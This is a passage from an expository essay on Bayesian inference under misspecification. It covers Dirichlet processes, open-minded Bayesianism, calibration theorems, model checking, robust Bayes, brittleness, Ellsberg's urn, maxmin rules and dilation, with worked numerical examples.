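Thomas Ferguson's Dirichlet process of 1973 puts a similar idea into a Bayesian prior. The agent chooses a base distribution, which is its initial guess about what observations look like, and a positive number α, which sets how much weight the guess carries. If the base distribution is continuous, then after n observations

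P(next is of a kind already seen k times) = k / (α + n)

P(next is of a new kind) = α / (α + n)

With α = 1 and n = 99, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is 1%, and the chance of at least one new kind among the next 99 observations is 50%. The formula does not depend on how varied the first 99 were. If every beetle so far belonged to a different species, an agent with α = 1 would still assign 1% to a new species, whereas the Good–Turing estimate would be 100%. An agent that also has a prior over α can learn from such variety.

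In *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), the statistician Sandy Zabell asked what justifies a rule of this sort. Standard theories of induction start from a fixed list of species. Zabell's observer records only which observations match (first kind, second kind, first kind again, third kind). This doesn't require naming the species in advance, so the observer can assign probabilities to these patterns before knowing what any species looks like. If the order of the observations doesn't affect these probabilities, a few further assumptions lead to the rule α/(α + n).

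Stuart Russell's research group extended the idea to unknown objects in 2005 with BLOG, a programming language presented by Brian Milch and colleagues. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn, notes its color and puts it back, without knowing how many balls there are or being able to tell balls of the same color apart. A BLOG program can state a prior over the number of balls and infer the probable number from the draws. Suppose there are equally likely to be one or two balls, and each is blue or green with equal probability. After ten blue draws in a row, the probability that there is only one ball is about two thirds. In earlier systems, the modeler usually had to list the objects beforehand. A BLOG program still has to declare the types of object, and it can't infer that the person drawing is color-blind unless the modeler included that possibility.

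These priors give a probability of meeting something new, but to choose an action, an agent must also know how good or bad the new thing would be. In Ferguson's model, the features of a new kind come from the base distribution, so the agent has already described everything it could meet. Zabell's observer needs no such description, so it cannot work out whether the next new kind of beetle is harmless or will eat the crop.

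### When a flexible prior misleads

Adding flexibility to a prior can make learning fail. In 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman considered an agent that repeatedly measures a fixed quantity. The measurement errors are symmetric around zero, but the agent doesn't know their distribution, so it uses a prior over distributions built from a Dirichlet process. This prior gives some probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the true one (in a standard sense of closeness). Yet for some true error distributions, the agent's beliefs never converge on the quantity's true value, however many measurements it takes.

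This happens because a Dirichlet process leads the agent to expect exact repeats. Continuous measurements don't repeat exactly, so the agent treats every error as a fresh draw from the base distribution. Diaconis and Freedman used the Cauchy distribution as the base, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, so their agent in effect estimates the quantity as if it knew the errors were Cauchy.

Suppose the true value of the quantity is 0, and half of the errors lie very close to −2 and half very close to +2. The average Cauchy log-likelihood then has two equal peaks, at about −1.73 and +1.73, and a dip at the true value. The posterior concentrates near one peak or the other and keeps switching between them, much as it did for the agent that considered only 1/4 and 3/4 as a fair coin's chance of heads. The result means that a prior can spread belief very widely and still contain a damaging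 assumption that is hard to see. It doesn't count against large priors in general, because a normal base distribution would have led to the right answer here.

### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

Putnam's alternative to Carnap's program was a method that relies on people to propose theories. At any time, it accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, quotes the guarantee that the method will eventually accept a true computable hypothesis h "if h is ever proposed". This condition is serious because no program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else.

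Wenmackers and Romeijn developed a related Bayesian method, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. The agent keeps a catch-all hypothesis alongside its stated ones and represents it by a set of probability assignments, because a catch-all has no definite likelihood. When someone proposes a new theory, a second updating rule splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities do not change, a requirement decision theorists call reverse Bayesianism.

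Suppose the food inspector had started with 45% on each kind of kitchen and 10% on the catch-all. After five positive tests, she thinks of contaminated strips and gives them 1 of the catch-all's 10 percentage points. As in the earlier calculation, contamination ends up almost certain, with a 98.6% share of the total probability of the three stated hypotheses. Old evidence can thus support a new theory, which is what Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted. But she had to choose the 1 point after seeing the results, and if she had chosen a hundredth of a point, contamination's share would have been 41%.

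*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that an agent with this freedom may lose the guarantee of merging with the truth, even after the truth is on its list. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent considers this hypothesis from the start. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads next. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, this proposal becomes about 1,000 times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis. If the next toss is tails, someone can propose another theory of the same kind. Giving later theories smaller priors may not help, because the advantage of a theory built to fit all the results so far doubles with every toss.

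The paper's remedy combines a limit on the priors of new hypotheses with a rule about old data. Under this rule, a new hypothesis is assigned the same likelihood for past observations as the agent gave them, so old evidence neither raises nor lowers its probability. This protects the agent from theories made to fit the data, but it would also stop the inspector from learning anything from her first five dishes. Her probability of contamination would stay at about 1%, and she would need five more positives to bring it to 97%. That may be reasonable when tests are cheap, but it is much harder to accept when the old evidence can't be collected again, as in much of astronomy or history.

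### Is the remaining error harmless?

Defenders of very large priors have a good reply to the worry that the truth may still lie outside the class. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, state it for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses its acts using Solomonoff's prior. Whatever sequence the world produces, computable or not, the log-likelihood of AIXI's predictions never falls more than a fixed amount behind that of any computable predictor. This holds because Solomonoff's prior is a mixture that gives every computable predictor a positive weight. The agent therefore needs to believe only that every method it might have used instead is computable, not that the world is. It seems odd to call the agent wrong if no usable method could have done much better.

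This is convincing for prediction, although the fixed amount can be large. Against a rival with a 1,000-bit program, the predictor may lose up to 1,000 bits, which is enough to give the actual outcome a probability of one in a thousand about a hundred times. An agent that gets many low-stakes attempts can tolerate this loss, but one that makes a few irreversible decisions probably can't.

Accurate predictions may also not be enough to decide what to do. A very short program prints "positive" forever, so a universal predictor in the inspector's place would soon forecast her test results almost perfectly. Those forecasts would be equally accurate whether the strips are dirty or every dish is infected, but she should close the restaurant only if the dishes are infected. Demski and Garrabrant note that when the truth is outside the class, bounded loss doesn't ensure good estimates of hidden variables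 or causal relationships. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

Their main objection is that AIXI has to be far larger than the world it learns about. A real agent is part of its world and can't hold even one complete description of it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* makes the related complaint that such an agent is wrongly certain that the world is computationally simple. The defenders' guarantee is weaker for any agent someone could build, because it covers only the predictors that agent has room to include.

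## Calibration and model checking, from 1980

Any class of hypotheses that a real agent can use will leave something out, so the agent would at least like to notice when its model fails. It could start by comparing its forecasts with what happens. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days to which she gives 70%, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts good, since someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as her forecast every day is also calibrated. But clear miscalibration seems like the sort of evidence that should make an agent doubt its model.

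### Dawid's theorem

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proves that a Bayesian agent is certain in advance that it will be well calibrated in the long run. Each day the agent forecasts the next day's weather, knowing how its earlier forecasts turned out. Test days may be selected by any rule that decides whether to include a day before its weather arrives. The rule could pick the days with a forecast near 30%, or the days that follow rain. After k test days, let pₖ be the proportion on which it rained and πₖ the average forecast. If the test days never run out, then

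pₖ − πₖ → 0

with probability 1 under the agent's own distribution.

The proof treats forecast errors like winnings in a fair game. The error on a test day is 1 minus the forecast if it rains, and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. Since the forecast is the agent's expectation given everything it knows, the agent expects an error of zero, whatever has happened so far. The proof divides the error on the k-th test day by k and adds up the results. This running sum is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. The variance of each error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum can't exceed (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/4, or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability 1, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error goes to zero.

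This argument does not refer to the real weather. On the strictly alternating coin, the forecasts of the agent that follows Laplace's rule approach 50%, and half of the tosses land heads, so the forecasts look well calibrated overall. If we select only the tosses that follow a head, the forecasts still average about 50%, but none of these tosses lands heads. The agent assigned such a record zero probability before the first toss.

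Dawid was more troubled by what the agent can do about a bad record. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value that she thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not, and the temperature exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. By her own probabilities, the chance of a count that high was about one in 1.8 billion. Her next median already takes all 100 days into account, and by definition her probability that the temperature will exceed it is one half. If she raises that median because of her record, as seems obviously right, she has two different probabilities for the same event on the same information. That makes her *incoherent*, meaning that her beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability.

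Under the theorem, a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to being miscalibrated. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, because miscalibration may well happen, and no realistic forecaster would be certain of her own calibration. Dawid points out that users of a computer program for medical diagnosis would modify or discard it if it proved miscalibrated, and he thinks a forecaster should treat her own probabilities the same way. The theory of coherence does not allow this, so his confidence in its universal applicability was "shaken". He also admits that revising probabilities incoherently is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts.

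In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane found the theorem quite reasonable. It means that the agent expects to learn, in the infinitely far future, whatever can be learned about tomorrow's rain. Kadane asked why the agent should change anything now, since no finite record contradicts a claim about the limit and the agent's distribution already determines how to respond to every possible record. But he also thought that no person could write down such a distribution. This suggests an answer to his question, because a real forecaster has never considered most of the records she might see, so a strange one can give her a reason to rethink her distribution.

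### Is the certainty arrogant?

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some prior could account for its own track record so well that it would never be miscalibrated. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled this out. Whatever the prior, the true probability of rain could depend on the forecast x. It could be x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. No forecast would then match the frequency of rain on the days it was issued. For example, it would rain on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. This resembles Putnam's diagonal argument, except that the forecaster need not be computable.

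Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that Bayesian theory requires an agent to be certain that it will converge to the truth (orgulity is an old word for pride). Suppose an agent sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and wants to know whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. For any Bayesian agent, there are infinitely many sequences on which its opinion never converges to the truth. One such sequence starts with zeros until the agent is 90% sure that the number is rational, continues with digits of an irrational number until the agent is 90% sure that it is irrational, then returns to zeros, and so on. If the agent never becomes 90% sure at some stage, that stage continues forever, and the agent fails on the resulting sequence instead. No method succeeds everywhere, so these failures are not a serious problem in themselves, but the agent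 gives the set of all sequences on which it fails a probability of zero.

One reply is to give up *countable additivity*, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, an agent can doubt that its opinions will converge. Dawid believed that his conclusion would survive this change in some form. Other critics object that an agent modest by Belot's standard would need extreme prior opinions of a different kind, for instance about how observed frequencies behave in the long run.

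Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears if we read the convergence results as statements about large but finite numbers of observations. This makes the certainty look less strange, because the forecaster whose medians were too low on 80 days out of 100 gave that record a tiny probability, but not zero. But she still has to treat the record as a coincidence, which is the problem Dawid raised.

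### Criticism outside the model

The statistician George Box had already proposed a division of labor. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, describes scientific learning as an alternation between *estimation*, which takes a model for granted and works out its parameters, and *criticism*, which asks whether the model is any good. A model M with parameters θ gives a joint probability to the parameters and the data y, and this splits into two factors:

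P(y, θ | M) = P(θ | y, M) · P(y | M)

Estimation uses the posterior, P(θ | y, M), while criticism uses P(y | M), the probability that the model as a whole gave to the data before they were observed. For the food inspector's five positive tests, that probability was about 0.00016, or 1 in 6,250. P(y | M) is the denominator in Bayes' theorem, so it cancels out whenever she compares her two hypotheses.

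Box (1982) holds that Bayes' theorem completely solves the problem of estimation and can help compare models, but can't do the most essential part of criticism because all its results are conditional on the model. That part requires comparing the data with what the model would produce in repeated samples. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore recommend using the posterior only after such a comparison has failed to discredit the model.

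A low P(y | M) is not enough to discredit the model M, because any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses, even an ordinary-looking one, has a probability of about one in a million. A check needs a *statistic*, a number that summarizes whatever feature of the data is in doubt.

### A predictive check, step by step

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend *posterior predictive checks*, which simulate new data from the fitted model. After 20 tosses that alternate between heads and tails, the earlier agent that follows Laplace's rule has a posterior centered on 50% heads, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

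Let the statistic T be the number of switches between heads and tails. The real data have 19, the most that 20 tosses allow. Now draw a chance of heads from the posterior, simulate 20 tosses with that chance, count the switches, and repeat many times. The simulated sequences have about nine switches on average. The *tail probability*, or p-value, is the share of simulations that are at least as extreme as the real data:

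P(T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data) | real data)

Here the probability is about 1.4 in a million. The fitted model would almost never produce tosses like these, although the posterior looks normal.

The same model passes easily when the statistic is the number of heads. The real data have ten heads, and 56% of simulations have at least that many. Some checks can't detect any misfit. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, studies a check that others had proposed for setting the learning rate in generalized updating, with the log-likelihood as its statistic. For a standard bell-curve model with unknown variance and a conventional vague prior, Le proves that the p-value doesn't depend on the data. In simulations, the p-value was the same whether the data came from a bell curve or a distribution with much heavier tails.

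In practice, Gelman and Shalizi prefer graphs to p-values. In one of their examples, Gelman and others had modeled how income affects voting in US presidential elections. The model allowed some states to lean more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Plots of the fitted curves against survey averages showed that this assumption was wrong. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The new model also failed its checks after the 2008 election, and the researchers expanded it again.

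### When every model is wrong

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named the situations a modeler may be in. In the *M-closed* setting, one of the models on the list is true, and a probability for each model makes literal sense. In the *M-complete* setting, the modeler can state her full beliefs about the data, but they are too unwieldy to work with, so she uses the listed models as stand-ins and judges each by how well it would do if her full beliefs were right.

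In the *M-open* setting, the modeler has no such full description. She knows that her models are wrong and can compare them only with the data. She can, for example, fit each model to some of the data and score its forecasts of the rest. An inspector who treats dishes as independent, knowing that they aren't, is in this position. A standard Bayesian agent always reasons as if it were in the M-closed setting, whatever its designer believes.

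### Is checking Bayesian?

Gelman and Shalizi call this mismatch between agent and designer a principal–agent problem, economists' term for a situation in which someone must rely on a representative whose interests differ from their own. The Bayesian agent, often a piece of software, assigns probability 1 to the exact truth being in its class of models. The principal is the scientist, who is fairly sure that none of those models is exactly true. Gelman and Shalizi say they have never seen a social science model that came close to including everything relevant. The scientist therefore has to check the agent's work with methods the agent lacks.

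They argue that this checking isn't a form of Bayesian updating. The tail probability is a valid posterior probability, calculated within the model, but under updating a low value is never a reason to drop the model. A check can also discredit a model before anyone has a rival to replace it. Physicists around 1900, for example, knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

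Gelman and Shalizi quote the strict Bayesian answer from a 1995 textbook by Mark Schervish. If the class contains every distribution you are willing to entertain, you can't reject it without giving up on probability models altogether. Any other distribution you are willing to entertain belongs in the class. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list all the distributions that might be right.

They also distrust posterior odds between models, because features of the prior that hardly affect the estimates can decide the comparison. Suppose 100 measurements of an effect have an average of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.1. One model sets the effect to zero, and the other gives it a bell-curve prior centered at zero. The data favor the first model by about 1.1 to 1 if the prior's standard deviation is 10, and by about 111 to 1 if it is 1,000. The second model's estimate of the effect is 0.3,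 give or take 0.1, in both cases.

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that a Bayesian who never checks a model is overconfident, but they want to keep Bayesian inference as the main method. Improbable data don't contradict a statistical model, so "falsification" needs a theory of when a misfit is bad enough, and Gelman and Shalizi don't supply one. Gelman and Shalizi also treat the prior as a device for stabilizing estimates. Morey and colleagues object that if the prior isn't a real probability, the posterior isn't either, and it becomes unclear what the p-values in a predictive check mean. When two psychological theories misfit the data in different ways, a researcher may not be able to tell from the checks which to prefer.

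A "humble Bayesian" states the odds between models instead of the probability of each. Odds of a million to one for model A over model B don't commit anyone to being 99.9999% sure of A, because there may be other possibilities besides A and B. In this view, models are representations, neither true nor false, and model checks help researchers decide whether conclusions about a model also apply to the world.

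An agent that states odds between hypotheses can still doubt all of them, but the odds give it no reason to. The agent that gave odds of 6,561 to 1 for a false hypothesis about a fair coin could have admitted that all its hypotheses might be wrong and still given the same odds. Barnard's old objection also applies, since an agent that has to act needs to know how likely the unlisted possibilities are. Morey and colleagues agree that model checking lies outside Bayesian confirmation theory, as does thinking up models. Gelman and Shalizi, in their *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), concede that they have no settled rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to matter.

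### Who reads the check?

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, suggests making the last step Bayesian too. According to the rejoinder, he argues that interpreting a check is itself an inference, which the brain's visual system may perform in a roughly Bayesian way when someone looks at a graph. Gelman and Shalizi find this possible and imagine programming an artificial intelligence to do the whole job. It could fit models and perhaps expand them by combining parts from a fixed stock. But they don't see how it could judge a discrepancy between real and simulated data without a "homunculus", a little person inside the program who looks at the plots.

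A program can compare a p-value with a threshold, but its designer chooses the statistic and the threshold. The same is true of a robot that tests its model of a person. If the program instead uses Bayes' rule to weigh the discrepancy, it needs the probability of such a discrepancy if all its models were false, which is again the likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis.

The inspector could have used such a check. Suppose she counts positive tests and simulates five dishes at a time from her posterior, which puts almost all its probability on a careless kitchen. All five dishes test positive in about one in 3,125 simulations, so the check gives her reason to distrust her model. But she still has to come up with alternative explanations herself, such as contaminated strips, one bad chicken or a kitchen that infects nine dishes in ten.

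## Robust Bayes and imprecise probability, from the 1980s

A failed model check can make the inspector distrust her model, but she still has to decide what to believe about the kitchen and whether to close it. From the 1980s on, many statisticians, philosophers and economists suggested that an agent in her position should reason with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, though they meant two rather different things by this.

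### One ideal prior, or a state of belief

On the first reading, there is one ideal prior that the agent would reach with unlimited time to think, and the set contains the candidates she can't yet rule out. She repeats the analysis with each of them and checks how much the conclusion changes. If it hardly changes, she can stop worrying about which prior is right. The statistician James Berger did much to develop this approach, *robust Bayesian analysis*, in the 1980s. It is useful because, as Jewson points out, specifying a prior means making infinitely many probability statements, and nobody working on a particular problem has time to think them all through.

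On the second reading, the set itself is the agent's state of belief, not a stand-in for an ideal prior. Philosophers call it a *credal set*. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this view, as did the statistician Peter Walley in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Elga (2010) opposes the view in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, but gives one of the best examples for it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems arbitrary. More time or a better brain wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin to support an exact number.

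In Walley's theory, the lowest probability of an event across the set is the most the agent would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and the highest is the least she would accept to sell one. A standard Bayesian agent has the same price for buying and selling. On either reading, the usual rule for updating on evidence is to apply Bayes' theorem to each member of the set separately.

### Ten percent contamination

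A robust analysis needs a systematic way to build the set. A popular one goes back to Peter Huber, who in 1964 studied data that mostly follow a neat distribution, with a small share coming from anywhere else. Statisticians later did the same to priors. Start from a prior π₀, choose a share ε, and take every mixture

(1 − ε) · π₀ + ε · q

where q may be any distribution over the hypotheses. Suppose π₀ gives two hypotheses 50% each and ε is 10%. The first hypothesis then has a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. If the agent sees evidence that is nine times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, the odds become 0.45/0.55 × 9, or about 7.4 to 1, at the lower end and 0.55/0.45 × 9, or 11 to 1, at the upper end. The range moves to 0.88–0.92. A second piece of evidence of the same strength moves it to 0.985–0.990.

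The inspector passes this test easily. With 10% contamination of her even prior, the probability that the kitchen is careful after five positive strips is between one in 3.9 million and one in 2.6 million. She would close the restaurant at either end of that range, even though the strips themselves may be dirty.

But if q can be a distribution over any hypotheses about the tests, not just her two kitchens, it can put its whole 10% on strips that always turn positive. Evidence then makes the range for the probability of dirty strips about ten times as wide, from between 0 and 10% before the first dish to between 0 and 99.9% after the fifth.

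### Brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows how sensitive Bayesian inference can be to errors in the model, but it begins with a case where the inference is robust. A bag contains 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. A coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91. If the "fair" coins really land tails 51% of the time and the agent also miscounts the coins as 100, the correct probability is 0.93, and the agent still calculates 0.91.

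Continuous measurements are different. Suppose each distribution in a standard model, with a standard prior, can shift by a small amount α in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By the theorem, if the measurements are precise enough, the possible posterior estimates of any quantity of interest, such as the mean of the distribution that produces the data, cover the entire range of values the quantity could have had under the prior. This holds for every α above zero and for any number of observations. The main condition, which most parametric models meet, is that the model gives very little probability to very small intervals. Cromwell's rule makes the problem worse, because a prior that excludes nothing gives the estimates the widest range to cover.

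Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, explain the result with four measurements between 0 and 1: 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The agent's model is a family of smooth curves, one for each possible mean θ. The true θ is 0.30, and the ordinary posterior estimate is 0.26. Suppose we cut a narrow notch around each of the four measurements in every curve with θ below 0.99, so that these curves give zero probability to values there. This barely changes the curves in total variation, but by Bayes' theorem every θ below 0.99 now has zero posterior probability. The estimate therefore jumps above 0.99, even though at θ = 0.99 the chance of four values as low as these is about 10⁻³⁸.

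Wallstrom and Higdon think this removes the problem, because nobody could know where to cut the notches before seeing the data or believe the notched curves afterward. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a robust analysis always searches for the worst prior after the data are in, so dismissing such priors because they depend on the data would mean dismissing robust Bayesian analysis altogether.

They also tried excluding the notches, by requiring every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of some fixed reference distribution's. In their example, the agent wants the probability that a measurement exceeds 3/4, and the only restriction on the priors makes 1/2 the highest possible estimate in advance. After the data, the highest possible estimate is

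1 / (1 + 1/α²)

With α = 1, the highest estimate stays at 1/2, but the agent can't learn anything because every distribution fits the data equally well. The highest estimate rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and to 0.99 with α = 10. If each data point gets its own tolerance, the factors multiply, so a tolerance of only 10% per point lets the highest estimate exceed 0.99 after 25 points. In their words, learning and robustness are "antagonistic properties".

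Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, counted the brittleness results among several unanswered challenges to Bayesian inference. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in an update also called *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, traced the effect to bounds computed after seeing data that some of the priors had made extremely improbable. This makes the effect less alarming for everyday statistics, since an extreme bound does not predict how often the method goes wrong. Still, a model can be very close to the truth in total variation and support almost any conclusion.

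Much depends on how one measures closeness. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, measures changes to a model by how much they change the log-likelihood of the data actually observed. The notched curves are then not close to the originals at all, because the notches send the log-likelihood of the four points to minus infinity. For changes that are small in this sense, Sprungk proves that the posterior changes only a little. For changes to the prior, with likelihoods scaled so that none exceeds 1, the bound is

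change in posterior ≤ (2 / Z) · change in prior

with both changes in total variation and Z the average likelihood of the data under the original prior. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) notes that the constants in such results typically depend on this quantity. The guarantee therefore weakens as Z shrinks, and Z usually shrinks as data accumulate. For the inspector's five positive strips, Z is 0.00016. If she had moved just 0.016% of her prior onto dirty strips, they would have ended up with a probability of about 50%. She could have checked her prior to the nearest tenth of a percent and missed this.

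### Ellsberg's urn and the maxmin rule

An analyst can treat a wide range as a warning and report it. An agent that has to act also needs a way to choose when the members of its set disagree. The case that persuaded many economists to look for one came from Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, and Formenti presents it as follows. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 1 or nothing:

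| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. No single probability distribution can produce both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. The pattern violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a postulate under which outcomes that two acts share can't affect the choice between them. Ellsberg thought that a fully rational person might choose this way, since the favored bet in each pair is the one with known odds.

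In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such choices an axiomatic basis. The standard independence axiom implies that if someone prefers act f to act g, they must also prefer a coin flip between f and any third act to a coin flip between g and that act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two acts must find a coin flip between them at least as good as either. With some more routine axioms, these hold if and only if the agent has a utility u and a credal set C and ranks every act f by

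min over p in C of ∫ u(f) dp

The *maxmin rule* picks the act whose worst expected utility over the set C is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, let C contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. The bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, because there may be no black balls. The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, and the bet on black or yellow 2/3. These values match the common preferences.

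The urn also shows why a coin flip can help. The bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case. But if the agent flips a fair coin to choose between them, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because half of black's probability plus half of yellow's is always 1/3.

### When the set does not rank the acts

Levi rejected judging an act only by its lowest expected utility across the set, as the maxmin rule does. His main condition, *E-admissibility*, permits an act only if it maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Walley discussed a more lenient condition, *maximality*, which permits an act unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

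The three rules can disagree about simple choices. Suppose the probability of rain is anywhere between 10% and 80%, and the agent can choose a bet that pays 10 if it rains, a bet that pays 10 if it stays dry, or a sure payment of 4. The expected value of the bet on rain could be as low as 1, if the probability of rain is 10%, and that of the bet on dry weather could be as low as 2, if it is 80%. The maxmin rule therefore selects the sure payment. E-admissibility rules it out, because at any given probability of rain one of the bets is worth at least 5. Maximality allows all three options, including the sure payment, because neither bet is worth more than 4 at every probability in the range.

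Neither E-admissibility nor maximality ranks the two bets against each other. The agent isn't indifferent between them, because adding a cent to the prize for rain would break a tie between equally good bets but would leave these two unranked. This seems a fair description of someone who doesn't know enough to compare two acts, but a machine would need a further rule to pick one. Levi allowed additional conditions that depend on the agent's values.

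### Dilation

Updating a credal set can cause *dilation*, an effect that cannot occur with a single distribution. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of it in 1993. Let X be a toss of a fair coin, and let Y be an independent toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The credal set contains one distribution for each probability b, from 0 to 1, that Y lands heads. Every distribution in the set gives X a probability of 1/2 of landing heads.

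Someone looks at both coins and truthfully reports whether they match. Under every distribution in the set, the probability of a match is

½ · b + ½ · (1 − b) = ½

If the coins match, the probability that X landed heads is ½b divided by ½, which is b. If they don't match, it is 1 − b. Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens the agent's probability of heads on X from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

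This can't happen to a standard Bayesian agent. Its present probability is the average of the probabilities it might have after learning, so they can't all lie on the same side of it. The same holds for each member of the credal set. If b is 0.9, heads on X goes to 90% after a match and to 10% after a mismatch, and these average to 50%. The set as a whole gets wider because its members disagree about whether a match makes heads on X more or less likely.

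I don't know of a good reason to call this an arithmetic mistake, and perhaps it isn't a mistake in the beliefs either.

An agent that knew the bias of Y could learn something about X from the report, but without knowing the bias, an agent can't tell whether a match is evidence for heads or for tails.

Dilation can also occur in medical testing. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) gives a condition under which a test widens the range of probabilities for a disease whether the result is positive or negative. This happens if the doctor can't rule out that the test is useless, meaning equally likely to be positive for sick and healthy patients, or that it is informative. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and the test is either right 90% of the time or no better than a coin flip. Before the test, the probability of disease is exactly 10%. Afterward, it lies between 10% and 50%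 if the result is positive, and between about 1% and 10% if it is negative.

Some researchers have looked for ways around dilation. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies other updating rules, under which the set can shrink instead of widening. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds further levels of confidence about the probabilities, and the highest level effectively avoids dilation.

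### Paying to avoid free information

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, observe that dilation conflicts with Good's theorem that free information is worth having. Suppose a maxmin agent can bet on heads on X, winning 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Every distribution in its set gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet is worth

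½ · 1.1 − ½ · 1 = 0.05

and the agent accepts. Now suppose it first hears whether the coins match. After either answer, the set contains a distribution under which X certainly landed tails, so the worst expected value of the bet is −1 and the agent declines. It can foresee all this. Betting now is worth 0.05 and hearing the answer first is worth 0, so it should pay anything up to 0.05 not to be told.

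As in Good's proof, the act that is best now remains available after every answer. A plan to bet regardless of the answer would be worth 0.05 under every distribution in the set, but the agent won't carry it out. After a match, the worst case is that Y always lands tails, and after a mismatch, it is that Y always lands heads. No single bias would make the bet bad after both answers, but under the maxmin rule the agent uses the worst case for each answer separately.

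E-admissibility is less extreme, since it would permit the bet after either answer. But it would also permit declining, so it doesn't restore the guarantee. Neth points out that a machine with imprecise probabilities might have no incentive to learn what people want, and cites 2008 work by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld on the value of information for such agents.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent can't have a credal set with more than one member. Suppose an agent's probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%, and the agent cares only about money. It knows it will get two offers in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both can't be rational.

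An agent with a single probability takes bet A if it thinks rain is less than 60% likely and bet B if it thinks rain is more than 40% likely, so it always takes at least one. For the agent with the range, E-admissibility makes each bet optional, so it may turn down both.

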